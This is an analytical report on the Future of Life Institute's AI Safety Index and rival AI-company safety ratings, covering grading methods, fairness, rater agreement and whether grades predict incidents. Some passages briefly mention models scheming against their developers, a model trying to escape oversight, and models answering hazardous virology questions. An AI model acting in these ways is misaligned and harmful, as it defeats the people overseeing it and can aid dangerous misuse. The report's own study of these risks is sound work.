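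Incidents strongly affected the grades for current harms. xAI received a failing grade after reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to generate child sexual abuse material and to make fake nude images of real people. Reviewers marked Meta down for its record on children's safety, including a $375 million jury finding. The institute had no results for Meta's flagship model from any of the four benchmark collections, so nearly half of Meta's indicators in this domain were blank.

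This edition added military use as an indicator, but reviewers explicitly weighed it in their comments only for Anthropic. They criticised its "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, though Anthropic refuses to allow domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. No reviewer's comment on xAI appears to mention the company's promise to supply military AI "without ideological constraints". Comments are optional, so reviewers may have taken xAI's position into account without saying so.

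Anthropic earned the highest grade for its safety framework because reviewers found its thresholds and lines of responsibility the most detailed. However, one reviewer thought Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause pledge had damaged frameworks throughout the industry. DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai and Alibaba had published no framework. Z.ai and Alibaba still got a D-, partly because they have dedicated safety teams. Their grade was only one step below that of xAI, which has a framework.

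The main text of last winter's index, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), also found no published framework at Z.ai. The institute's late-2025 table lists one, but that entry is therefore probably wrong or based on something the company had not made public, so it is weak evidence that Z.ai kept its Seoul promise.

Existential safety has the lowest grades. Even Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had "no explicit safety strategy", and they did better than the others mainly because they publish more safety research and support more outside researchers. One reviewer objected to relying on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because "detection is not prevention". (The institute's summary puts the ceiling in this domain at C-, but the highest grade in the table is a D+.)

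On governance, Anthropic and OpenAI were the only companies with a published whistleblowing policy. Meta's policy was reasonable as written, but reviewers lowered the company's grade because it had enforced a non-disparagement agreement. On information sharing, only Anthropic published both a description of how its models should behave and its system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. OpenAI and Google DeepMind lost marks for opposing safety laws while their leaders spoke about the dangers of AI.

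### What the letters leave out

Averaging Z.ai's published domain grades does not reproduce its overall score. The letter grades convert to 0, 1.7, 0.7, 0, 0 and 1.0, which average 0.57, but the published overall score is 0.88.

The winter edition gave the number behind every domain grade, which explains the gap: the institute rounds down. DeepSeek scored 1.67 for current harms, 0.03 short of a C-, and got a D+. An F can stand for any score below 0.7. DeepSeek got an F for its safety framework, where it scored 0.55, and another for existential safety, where it scored zero.

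Each of Z.ai's letters therefore stands for a range:

| Domain | Letter | Lowest possible score | Score must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | 0 | 0.7 |
| Current harms | C- | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Safety frameworks | D- | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Existential safety | F | 0 | 0.7 |
| Governance | F | 0 | 0.7 |
| Information sharing | D | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| **Average** | | **0.57** | **1.07** |

The published 0.88 is well within the range, so it is consistent with the method. But averaging the letters can also put companies in the wrong order. Alibaba would score 0.68 that way and rank above Z.ai, while the published scores put Z.ai ahead by 0.01. Neither result is a good reason to prefer one company to the other. The summer report gives only letters for the domains, so readers can't repeat the full calculation, which they could do for the winter edition.

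OpenAI's grade has the opposite problem, since the letter changed although the score barely moved. The overall score fell from 2.31 to 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. Google DeepMind's score fell more than twice as much, from 2.08 to 2.01, but it kept its C. The institute listed OpenAI's new grade as a C in the table but a C+ in one paragraph of the text. Axios reported the C.

OpenAI's steady overall score also masks larger changes within the domains. Its risk assessment score fell from 3.00 to below 2.7, while its current harms score rose from 1.77 to at least 2.0. A customer who cares mainly about testing for dangerous abilities would want to know about the drop in risk assessment, which the overall score barely reflects.

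### What can move a trend

Seven of the eight companies graded in both editions scored lower in the summer than in the winter, and only Meta scored higher. Several features of the index changed between the two editions, so the lower scores may not mean that the industry became less safe or that it did not improve as the dangers grew.

The two new indicators, on safety incidents and military use, are both in the current harms domain. They gave reviewers new reasons to lower a grade there, although Anthropic and OpenAI both improved. The institute also showed the panel relevant parts of new American state laws, which may have raised expectations. And the reviewers were grading different models. Anthropic's flagship was Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the winter edition and Opus 4.7 in the summer edition.

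The panel also changed. Robert Trager of the University of Oxford joined, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT and Jessica Newman of the University of California, Berkeley, are no longer on it. One reviewer can noticeably change a company's score because few reviewers grade each domain. The institute doesn't publish how many, but every winter score for current harms is consistent with an average of three grades (or six). With three graders, a reviewer who lowers a company's grade by one full letter in one domain reduces its domain score by 0.33 and its overall score by 0.06, nearly twice what OpenAI lost.

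Companies can also change their grades by telling the institute more or less. xAI answered the survey in the winter but not in the summer, the first time it had not responded since the first edition. Much of the winter evidence on its whistleblowing policy came from its survey answers. In the summer, its governance score fell from 1.20 to below 0.7, and its information sharing score fell from 2.20 to below 1.3. These two drops account for at least 0.23 of its overall loss of 0.52. Some of xAI's decline may therefore reflect the missing survey response rather than worse practice. Meta skipped the winter survey but answered in the summer, and its information sharing score rose from 0.85 to at least 1.3.

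Ranks can be even more misleading. The institute's main findings include xAI's fall from fourth place to seventh. DeepSeek lost slightly more points than xAI, dropping from 1.02 to 0.47, but its rank barely changed because it was already near the bottom. Alibaba rose from eighth to sixth even though its score fell.

A reader can reasonably believe that xAI did worse in the summer edition, because its score fell by a large amount and reviewers gave specific reasons for its low grades. Changes of a few hundredths aren't worth interpreting without the reviewers' individual grades, which the institute keeps confidential. Without those grades, readers also can't tell whether a C came from three reviewers who agreed or from an A and two Ds.

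### How the panel grades Chinese companies

Since the winter 2025 edition, the grading sheets have included a summary of Chinese law. It covers binding national laws, local regulations, voluntary standards, drafts and policy documents, and how much each influences companies. The institute added it so that reviewers would not judge Chinese companies by the norms of countries where developers publish more and face fewer government requirements.

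| Edition | Summary of Chinese law? | Z.ai | DeepSeek | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | No | 0.62 | 0.37 | 2.10 |
| Winter 2025 | Yes | 1.12 | 1.02 | 2.31 |
| Summer 2026 | Yes | 0.88 | 0.47 | 2.28 |

The first row comes from the summer 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). Both Chinese companies did much better once reviewers had the summary, and they improved more than OpenAI. But in the same edition, the panel gained two members, including Yi Zeng, an AI professor in Beijing, and several indicators changed. DeepSeek then lost most of its gain while reviewers still had the summary. The summary may have helped, but it doesn't explain the whole pattern.

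Its effect should also differ between domains. For risk assessment, the institute found no binding national rule in China on the most severe risks from advanced models. A Shenzhen regulation requires assessments of high-risk applications but does not apply to Z.ai, DeepSeek or Alibaba. The summary therefore gave reviewers little reason to excuse missing tests, and all three companies got an F. For current harms, by contrast, Chinese law requires labels on AI-generated content and protection of users' data.

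For watermarking, the sheet gives DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba a single shared "yes", supported by a description of the national labelling standard rather than a test of whether any of the three labels its output. The same entry mentions that the government has taken action against companies that broke the rules, so the standard's existence can't prove that a particular company follows it. Reviewers needed examples of labelled output from each company, which would have been easy to collect.

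Reviewers were aware of this difficulty. The institute says of all three companies that the rating "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment" and not the company's leadership on safety. It also gives them the same three main recommendations, word for word. This repetition suggests that reviewers had too little evidence about each company to say much about how the companies differ. Reviewers described leaving existential safety entirely to the government as "complete passivity".

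Of Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, only Z.ai answered the survey, but this did little for its grade in risk assessment, which all three failed. Z.ai told the institute that it had commissioned no outside tests before releasing its model. In the winter edition, reviewers had given it 1.50 in this domain and praised it for letting outside evaluators publish results without censorship. The fall to below 0.7 accounts for more than half of the drop in its overall score.

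Some of the benchmark results are more favourable. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-max-preview had the highest average on HELM Safety, a set of Stanford University tests, with 0.98 compared with 0.97 for GPT-5.5. Z.ai's GLM 5.1 came first on another Stanford benchmark, AIR-Bench, which measures how often a model refuses requests that break laws or company policies. But on a set of hazardous virology questions, where a lower score is better, Qwen and GLM both scored above 98, compared with 84 for GPT-5.5 and 42 for Claude Opus 4.7. They seem to have answered nearly every question that experts thought a model should refuse. A C- for current harms is a plausible compromise between these results.

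### Whether the standard is fair across countries

The Future of Life Institute applies one absolute scale to every company, whatever its size or location. For some questions this is clearly right. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, the danger and the need to test for it are the same whether the developer is in Beijing or San Francisco. A more lenient grade for the Chinese company would mislead anyone deciding whether to use its model.

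The case is weaker for indicators that measure participation in particular institutions. Two of the ten information-sharing indicators concern a G7 reporting scheme and an EU code of practice, and China belongs to neither body. No indicator specifically covers the AIIA commitments, which Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba have signed. Reviewers did give some credit in the frameworks domain for signing safety commitments, though one dismissed these commitments as "generic".

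Reviewers also have to decide how to treat a lack of reported incidents. On governance, some found "not much to evaluate" at Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. All three got an F. Alibaba, which at least has a code of ethics with channels for complaints, got a D-, although the evidence included retaliation against an employee who had reported a sexual assault. A lack of reported incidents means less in a country where journalists and employees have less freedom to report them, so reviewers were probably right not to give much credit for it.

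The opposite complaint also has some merit, since the summary could make the index too generous to Chinese companies. Reviewers receive it as context for interpreting what those companies do and disclose, but they receive the European code and American state laws as a baseline for what companies are expected to do. If a reviewer credits Alibaba for obeying a law, they should also credit Anthropic for publishing a framework that California requires. The institute leaves this to each reviewer's judgement. It also admits that it isn't obvious whether American companies are more likely to keep their own promises than Chinese companies are to follow draft laws and standards.

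The index would be fairer if it gave separate grades for what a company does to reduce danger and for how much it tells the public. Until it does, the domain grades are better than the overall score for comparing a Chinese company with an American one.

### What the institute could not check

The institute says it "cannot independently verify individual company claims" and has to assume that official reports are truthful, which it considers a significant limitation. For example, Google DeepMind told the institute that it pays outside testers but has measures to ensure that payment does not depend on their conclusions, and the panel had no contracts to inspect. A company that gave a false but reassuring answer could get a better grade than one that, like Z.ai, admitted a gap.

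The institute also has trouble distinguishing poor safety from poor disclosure. It chose indicators for which it could find meaningful evidence, and this left out some important subjects. No indicator measures how much a company spends on protecting its model weights from theft, because companies rarely disclose this spending. Reviewers can judge only the security promises a company writes into its framework. Safety culture is also hard to observe from outside.

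The institute considers benchmark results only a baseline for assessing current harms. They don't capture harms such as psychosis associated with chatbots, effects on education or the concentration of power. They may also describe a different model from the rest of the evidence. For xAI, the sheets use Grok 4.1 for the risk assessment, Grok 4.3 for benchmarks and Grok 4.2 for watermarking and privacy.

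The evidence is also six months old. It predates Z.ai's delayed release of GLM-5.3, METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic, and Anthropic's decision to postpone its next model. Readers should check whether a company has since changed the practice that matters to them.

### The publisher's position

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for limits on AI and lobbies governments in the United States and Europe. In October 2025 it issued a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable. The index also has a campaigning purpose. A two-page summary of the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes the aim as "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards", which low grades do better than high ones.

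The institute's staff do not set the grades, and it publishes the evidence that the reviewers saw, along with the companies' survey answers, so anyone can check what a grade was based on. But the institute chooses the companies, the indicators, the evidence and the panel. It picked reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. This seems to refer mainly to financial ties, since several reviewers have strong public views. Sneha Revanur leads Encode, an organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. David Krueger, of the University of Montreal, called the companies' lack of progress "scandalous" on the results page of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Such views don't disqualify an expert, and a panel of company employees would have worse problems, but a more varied panel might have graded less harshly.

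Companies also earn credit on some indicators for cooperating or agreeing with the institute, such as by answering its survey or endorsing the statement on superintelligence. In the winter edition, reviewers acknowledged that Z.ai's leadership had endorsed the statement. If a reviewer weighed all ten information sharing indicators equally, going from an F to an A on one of them would add about 0.07 to the overall score. That is more than Z.ai's lead over Alibaba, or the 0.05 by which xAI missed a D-. A company that sincerely opposes a ban on superintelligence could lose those points without being any less careful about safety.

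The existential safety domain reflects the institute's priorities most directly. The institute notes that the leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address existential safety, and includes it because many researchers consider planning for such risks urgent. In the winter results, removing the domain raises Anthropic's score from 2.67 to 2.96 and its grade from a C+ to a B-, while xAI's score rises from 1.17 to 1.33. Every company that scored above zero in the domain improves without it, and all eight companies stay in the same order.

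## Finding out whether a rating measures safety

Nobody has a direct measure of how safe an AI company is, so nobody can check its grade against the right answer. Four questions provide indirect evidence:

- Agreement: do different raters put the companies in a similar order?
- Independence: did the raters reach their results separately, or did they share evidence?
- Content: how much of a grade depends on what a company does, and how much on what it publishes?
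- Prediction: do companies with higher grades go on to have fewer or less serious incidents?

Agreement among raters is weak evidence by itself that a rating measures safety, because several raters can make the same mistake. The most convincing evidence would be that the rating predicts safety outcomes, but nobody appears to have tested this for AI companies.

### The other raters

SaferAI scores the commitments in companies' safety frameworks. AI Lab Watch, a website run by Zach Stein-Perlman, covers more than commitments. In July 2025, it scored seven companies in seven categories. Risk assessment had the largest weight, 27%, followed by preparation for models that scheme against their developers, at 21%. Sharing information about risks counted for only 8%. All the scores were low, from 27% for Anthropic to 1% for DeepSeek. Stein-Perlman described the scores and weights as largely judgement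 calls and wrote, "I endorse the words more than the numbers." The site was last updated in September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures only how much developers disclose, so a high score doesn't imply strong safety commitments. IBM scored 95 out of 100 in the 2025 edition, although it had not published the safety framework it promised in Seoul.

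An April 2026 assessment from the University of California, Berkeley, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta followed a set of high-priority risk-management practices to varying degrees, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). The assessment called for better documentation and controls, including after a model's release.

### Do the raters agree?

SaferAI, AI Lab Watch and the Future of Life Institute scored the same five companies in July 2025. The SaferAI figures below are as reported by TIME, and the last column is from the summer 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index.

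| Company | SaferAI | AI Lab Watch | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% (1st) | 27% (1st) | 2.64 (1st) |
| OpenAI | 33% (2nd) | 17% (3rd) | 2.10 (2nd) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% (4th) | 21% (2nd) | 1.76 (3rd) |
| Meta | 22% (3rd) | 5% (4th) | 1.06 (5th) |
| xAI | 18% (5th) | 3% (5th) | 1.23 (4th) |

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, summarises how similar two orderings are:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

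Here n is the number of companies, d is the difference between a company's two ranks, and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences. Identical orders give 1, fully reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give 0 on average.

The differences in rank between SaferAI and AI Lab Watch are 0 for Anthropic, 1 for OpenAI, 2 for Google DeepMind, 1 for Meta and 0 for xAI. The squares sum to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. The correlation is also 0.7 between SaferAI and the AI Safety Index, and it is 0.8 between AI Lab Watch and the AI Safety Index.

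Even figures this high prove very little when they cover only five companies. Five companies can be ordered in 120 ways. Of these, 14 (12%) would correlate with a given ranking at 0.7 or more, and eight (7%) at 0.8 or more. Researchers usually want a result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time, which here would require a correlation of at least 0.9.

The correlations also depend on small differences in scores. If Google DeepMind had scored three points higher with SaferAI, it would have overtaken Meta, and both of SaferAI's correlations would have risen to 0.9. SaferAI's scoring isn't precise enough for a gap that small to mean much. In the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), a sheet of SaferAI's scores from that summer, Anthropic got 26% for risk analysis. Stelling and colleagues later gave it 21%, apparently for the same version of its framework.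 That difference changes the total by just over one point, about the same as the gap between Meta and Google DeepMind in their paper.

A rating should also stay about the same over time unless the companies change. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) covered six companies that were also in the July 2025 edition. The two rankings of these companies have a correlation of 0.77, so the two editions agreed about as closely as the index and AI Lab Watch did. Zhipu dropped from fourth of the six to last. Some companies changed in those seven months, but the institute also revised its indicators.

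The three raters agree only roughly. All of them rank Anthropic first and xAI last or second to last. They disagree about whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind comes second, and about whether Meta belongs near the middle or at the bottom.

### Why raters disagree

Investors have faced this problem for decades with ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) conduct. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six major agencies' ESG ratings of the same 924 companies. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, while credit ratings from different agencies have a correlation of 0.99.

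Berg and colleagues used Pearson correlations, which compare the scores themselves instead of the ranks. By that measure, the three AI raters agree with one another more closely than most ESG agencies do, with correlations of 0.68, 0.86 and 0.92. But the comparison favors the AI raters, because it covers only five companies and almost any rater would notice the large gap between Anthropic and xAI. Berg and colleagues found that ESG agencies seldom give completely opposite verdicts either; the difficulty is in telling the leaders from the average companies.

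Credit ratings agree so well partly because they have a clear target, the probability that a borrower will default, and because companies report their finances under mature common standards. In AI safety, by contrast, one rater may focus on biological weapons and another on privacy, and each company decides how to describe its own tests.

To find out where the ESG disagreement came from, Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories. They worked out how each agency combined the categories into a rating and then divided the disagreement into three parts:

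| Source of disagreement | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | 56% | One agency judges labour practices by staff turnover, another by court cases |
| Scope | 38% | One agency counts lobbying, another ignores it |
| Weight | 6% | Both count lobbying, but one thinks it matters more |

No one has done the same calculation for AI ratings, and there are too few companies to do it well. Still, scope seems to explain more of the disagreement among AI raters than measurement does. Google DeepMind is the clearest case. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, told TIME that Google DeepMind scored low because it made few solid commitments, although it did some good safety research. Google DeepMind complained to TIME that the ratings did not count all of its safety work. AI Lab Watch does count research, and gave Google DeepMind 56% for it, compared with 37% for OpenAI. Google DeepMind's second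 place at AI Lab Watch gives its complaint some support.

AI raters can agree quite closely when they cover the same subject. On risk assessment, AI Lab Watch and the AI Safety Index both rank Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Google DeepMind third, with Meta and xAI far behind. Stelling and colleagues attribute the differences between their ranking and the others to scope, and describe the assessments as complementary.

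Weights matter little in AI Lab Watch's ratings, as with the ESG agencies. If its seven categories counted equally, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI would stay in the same order, and Meta and xAI would tie.

Berg and colleagues also found a halo effect. Even after they accounted for differences between companies and between categories, an agency that scored a company highly in one category tended to score it highly in others. This effect explained 15% of the variation in category scores. Anthropic led five of the six domains in the summer 2026 AI Safety Index, which could mean that it is better in most areas, or that reviewers' general opinion of the company influenced their grades. Outsiders cannot test for a halo effect as Berg and colleagues did, because the Future of Life Institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential.

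### How independent are the raters?

Some of the agreement arose because the ratings shared material. The Future of Life Institute imported SaferAI's assessment into the safety frameworks domain of its summer 2025 edition and used AI Lab Watch's tracker of safety research in the existential safety domain. The panel's evidence included percentages for individual criteria. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025) gave Anthropic 75% for having a risk officer with enough resources and the other four companies 0%.

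The panel's grades for frameworks match SaferAI's scores closely. SaferAI gave Anthropic 35% and OpenAI 33%, and the panel gave both a C. SaferAI gave Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI between 18% and 22%, and the panel gave all three a D+. The reviewers may have reached the same view on their own, but they had SaferAI's findings available to them. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter described SaferAI's findings as similar to those of the index, but this similarity is not separate confirmation.

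In the summer 2026 edition, the institute still used SaferAI's indicators and evidence but left all the scoring to its panel. This makes the grades more independent, though a gap in SaferAI's evidence could still affect both ratings. The institute also continued to use AI Lab Watch's research tracker and added more recent work.

The direct overlap doesn't explain all the agreement. Without the safety frameworks domain, the July 2025 index ranks the five companies in the same order, so its correlation with SaferAI is still 0.7.

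The raters also share sources and concerns, a kind of dependence that is harder to see and to remove. All three rely mainly on public documents, so a company that hides a problem can mislead all of them at once. Stein-Perlman writes on the site that he worries powerful AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and Axios notes that several members of the AI Safety Index panel have significant concerns about advanced AI. Because of this overlap, the three ratings together provide less evidence than they would if the raters used different documents and looked for different dangers.

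### How much of a grade is disclosure?

The table sorts the 37 indicators in the summer 2026 AI Safety Index by what a company has to do to earn credit:

| Domain | Publish, sign or state something | Do something that outsiders learn about mainly from the company | Do something that outsiders can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Current harms | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | 0 | 0 |
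| Existential safety | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Governance | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Information sharing | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| **All indicators** | **18** | **7** | **12** |
| **Estimated share of the score** | **51%** | **20%** | **29%** |

Publishing system prompts belongs in the first column, running tests for dangerous abilities in the second, and performing well on an outside benchmark in the third. The shares are calculated with equal weights for the indicators within each domain, although reviewers choose their own weights. Some placements are debatable. For instance, published safety research is in the first column because the indicator measures whether companies publish it, but doing the research is also conduct. Moving it would reduce the first column's share from 51% to 47%.

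On this estimate, about half of the score depends on disclosure itself, and another fifth depends on conduct that the company must describe to get credit. Those descriptions don't always satisfy reviewers. According to the Future of Life Institute, reviewers for the winter 2025 edition complained that companies' tests covered too few risks and had weak validity, and that the outside reviewers were not truly independent.

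Two invented companies show how this can affect a grade. The first, Quiet, tests its models thoroughly and protects them well, but publishes and signs nothing. It earns an A on everything outsiders can observe and an F on everything else. Its score is 0.29 × 4.0 = 1.16, which is a D.

The other company, Chatty, publishes every document the index covers, so it gets an A for disclosure. It gets a C for its tests, which are poor but well described. Its products do badly on benchmarks and cause serious incidents, so it gets an F for everything outsiders can observe. Its score is 0.51 × 4.0 + 0.20 × 2.0 = 2.44, or a C+, which is the best grade the institute has given any company.

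No real company is this extreme, and a human panel might mark Chatty down everywhere once it had read about the incidents. But the example shows why a company with a C+ isn't necessarily safer than one with a D. SaferAI's ratings have this weakness to a greater degree because they depend entirely on a published text. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings may be too low for companies with good practices and sparse documents, and too high for those that promise a lot and do little.

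Benchmark results offer a partial check, since a company can't improve them by publishing more policies. The Future of Life Institute's *Stanford's HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) gives scores on AIR-Bench, the test of refusals, for the eight companies in the winter 2025 index:

| Company | Overall rank | Benchmark score | Benchmark rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 0.90 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 0.93 | 1 |
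| Google DeepMind | 3 | 0.74 | 4 |
| xAI | 4 | 0.40 | 8 |
| Z.ai | 5 | 0.55 | 6 |
| Meta | 6 | 0.71 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 7 | 0.48 | 7 |
| Alibaba | 8 | 0.79 | 3 |

The rank correlation is only 0.45, even though the benchmark is one of the indicators behind the overall grade. Most of that correlation comes from the top three companies. Among the other five, which all got a D or a D- according to Fortune (2025), the correlation is −0.7, so the companies with higher overall grades tended to have models that refused less. This is weak evidence, because the five overall scores were within 0.2 points of each other. But a buyer who wanted a model that refuses illegal requests would have made the wrong choice by picking xAI over Alibaba because of xAI's higher grade.

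Benchmarks also have problems. The Future of Life Institute's *Stanford's HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) reports HELM Safety scores between 0.84 and 0.98 for the six companies with results. Nearly all of the difference came from one of the benchmark's five parts, HarmBench, which tests whether models comply with harmful requests. xAI scored 0.40 on HarmBench and OpenAI 0.98, while every company scored at least 0.92 on each of the other four parts.

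Raters do have reasons to reward disclosure. Outsiders can't check a safety practice they know nothing about, and a company that publishes its test results lets others find its mistakes. A company with good results also has a reason to publish them, so withholding them is some evidence that the results are bad. Stelling and colleagues add that detailed commitments may expose a company to legal liability, but regard this as part of the accountability that frameworks are meant to provide.

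Inferring weak safety practices from a company's silence is less reliable for security, where companies have good reasons to say little. It also becomes less reliable as disclosure becomes compulsory. When publishing a framework was optional, doing so showed some willingness to be held to account. Now that California requires large developers to publish one, doing so shows only that the company obeys the law, and raters have to check the framework's contents and whether the company follows it.

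### Do higher-rated companies have fewer incidents?

No published study appears to have tested whether AI safety ratings predict incidents. Stelling and colleagues write that a company could become substantially safer by copying the best clauses from other companies, "assuming Framework quality correlates with risk reduction", but nobody has shown that it does.

The obvious test is to take the grades from one edition of a rating, count each company's incidents over the following year, and see whether companies with better grades had fewer. The count has to start after the grading, because past incidents already affect the AI Safety Index's grades.

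A simple count of incidents would also make widely used products look more dangerous. Suppose one company has 800 million users and 40 serious incidents in a year, while another has 20 million users and 5 incidents. The larger company has eight times as many incidents, but its rate is 0.05 per million users, compared with 0.25 for the smaller company. Lawsuits raise the same problem. The Future of Life Institute notes that people have sued OpenAI and Google over deaths allegedly linked to their chatbots. Both are among the institute's three highest-rated companies, but they also have enormous numbers of users. Adjusting for the number of users is still crude, because an agent that works for hours with access to a company's systems has more chances to do damage than a chatbot that answers one question.

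The number and severity of incidents also depend on how capable a model is. A model that can't write a working cyberattack can't cause an incident that way, however careless its developer is. The highest-rated companies also build some of the most capable models, so they could have more serious incidents even if their precautions were better. A fair test would compare models of similar capability and treat open-weight models separately because their developers can't monitor every copy.

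Candour may be the hardest factor to account for. Anthropic disclosed its late evaluations, and a company that hid the same lapse would have a cleaner record. If candid companies get better grades and also report more of their own failures, a rating could look useless or even harmful when it is neither. Researchers could reduce this problem by counting only incidents that others discovered, such as those in court records, but the count would still be skewed because journalists and lawyers scrutinise famous companies more.

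Incidents can also affect grades. In summer 2025, OpenAI was the only company in the index that had published its full whistleblowing policy, and the Future of Life Institute gave it credit for this. OpenAI had published the policy only after the press revealed its restrictive non-disparagement terms, so the scandal indirectly helped its grade.

A proper test would therefore need, for each company:

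- a dated grade, preferably with separate scores for disclosure and conduct
- incidents after that date, with a common scale of severity and a note of who discovered each one
- the amount and type of use, including use by agents
- the abilities of the models involved, and whether their weights were public

Much of this is not public. The Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) found uneven progress in how well 13 organisations document the effects of their models. It also warns that recent laws and voluntary commitments increasingly have companies share information privately. Companies must report serious incidents to state governments, so those governments will probably be able to run a better test than academics can.

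Even with perfect data, a sample of nine companies is so small that a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.6 before chance became an unlikely explanation. Adding more editions of the rating helps less than it seems to, because most of the companies are the same each time. Counts of ordinary incidents also cannot show whether a rating predicts a catastrophe that has never happened, because a company might be good at preventing embarrassing chatbot answers but poor at controlling a model that tries to escape oversight.

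Illinois's compulsory audits, which start in 2028, may allow a better test without waiting for people to get hurt. If the published audit reports are detailed enough, researchers could compare each company's earlier rating with what the auditors found. This would test whether a grade based on public documents predicts what happens inside the company, which is closer to what most readers want to know.

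### The case for rough ratings

Raters don't claim to have solved these problems. Campos told Chow (2024) that SaferAI's ratings were meant to develop a clear standard for how companies handle risk. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told TIME that the institute wanted people to see which companies were "walking the walk". The institute's index is better at showing which companies have published safety plans than which ones follow them, though knowing who has published a plan is still useful.

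The best defence of safety ratings is that people will compare AI companies anyway. Without a rating, a busy customer or legislator is likely to rely on advertising, reputation or a leaderboard of model abilities, none of which is good evidence of safety. If a rating's evidence is published, they can at least dispute it. Stelling and colleagues also point out that when one company makes a commitment, its competitors find it harder to call the same commitment impractical, and a comparison shows which companies have made it.

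Whether ratings have made companies improve is less clear. Between October 2024 and July 2025, xAI's score from SaferAI rose from 0% to 18% and Meta's from 14% to 22%. But both companies published frameworks in that period because of the Seoul deadline, and SaferAI changed its method, so not much of the increase can be credited to the ratings. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's scores fell over the same period.

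ESG research offers some evidence that a noisy rating is better than none. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) find that ESG scores contain some signal, especially about stock returns, despite the disagreement between rating agencies. They oppose making all agencies use the same method, because this would lock in an imperfect measure, make it easier for companies to manipulate and discourage improvements. These are also reasons to have several AI safety raters with different methods.

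Combining their results can then cancel out some of the errors. Averaging the three rankings from July 2025 puts Anthropic first, followed by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. This order depends less on any one rater's choices, such as SaferAI's decision to ignore research. However, averaging doesn't remove errors that all the raters share. All three underrate a careful company that publishes little, so their average does too. A rater with access to companies' internal records could correct this, but a fourth rater who read the same documents would not.

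## Using a rating to buy, invest, insure or regulate

Buyers, investors, insurers, company boards and regulators may all want to measure how safely an AI company operates, but they make different decisions. A buyer needs to know how one product will behave, while an investor worries about losses across a whole corporation. The overall letter grade suits none of them well because it averages in domains that may be irrelevant to their decisions. A rough rating is most useful for deciding where to look first, since a wrong grade then leads only to some extra questions.

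### Buyers: choosing between two suppliers

eWeek describes the AI Safety Index as more useful for checking how suppliers govern themselves than for ranking products. It advises buyers to request current test results, independent tests where available, incident procedures, details of monitoring after release, and explanations for any major change in safety commitments. No buyer appears to have published a case in which an AI safety grade decided a purchase, so the buyer in this example is invented, though the grades are real.

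A European travel company wants an assistant that answers customers and changes their bookings. It could rent access to Meta's model, which Meta would host, or download an open-weight Qwen model from Alibaba and run it on its own servers. Meta has the better overall grade, a D+ against Alibaba's D-. The buyer ignores this and sets minimums for the three domains that matter most to the purchase:

| Domain | Why it matters here | Minimum | Meta | Alibaba |
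|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current harms | Customers will use the product directly | C- | D- (fails) | C- (passes) |
| Risk assessment | Somebody should have tested the model | D+ | D+ (passes) | F (fails) |
| Information sharing | The buyer needs to hear about problems | D | D+ (passes) | D (passes) |

Minimums work better than an average here because a company can't make up for a harmful product by publishing more documents. But each supplier fails one of the minimums, so the buyer has to ask whether other evidence could make up for the failure.

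Alibaba's F reflects missing tests, which the buyer can pay an independent laboratory to run. Meta's D- is harder to address because, although the buyer can run the safety benchmarks for which the institute had no results, no test will change Meta's record on children's safety. That record matters less for an assistant that only adults can use.

The buyer then uses contracts to get evidence that the rating doesn't provide:

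| What the rating leaves open | Meta's hosted model | Qwen on the buyer's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Whether anyone tested this exact version | Meta supplies dated results and names the outside testers | A laboratory tests the downloaded file and records its fingerprint |
| What happens when the model changes | 30 days' notice, with a right to retest or leave | The laboratory tests each new version before the buyer installs it |
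| Which filters are switched on | Meta lists them and promises to keep them on | The buyer or a contractor builds and tests them |
| Who reports a new weakness | Meta, within 72 hours | A contractor hired to watch for them |
| Who protects customers' data | Meta, with limits on storage and a right to inspect | The buyer, whose own systems need a security audit |

For the open-weight model, most of these contracts are with the laboratory and the contractor. Someone who downloads a free model usually gets a licence but no promise that the model is safe or that the developer will fix it. The buyer could pay Alibaba Cloud for support but should find out which country's courts would hear a dispute.

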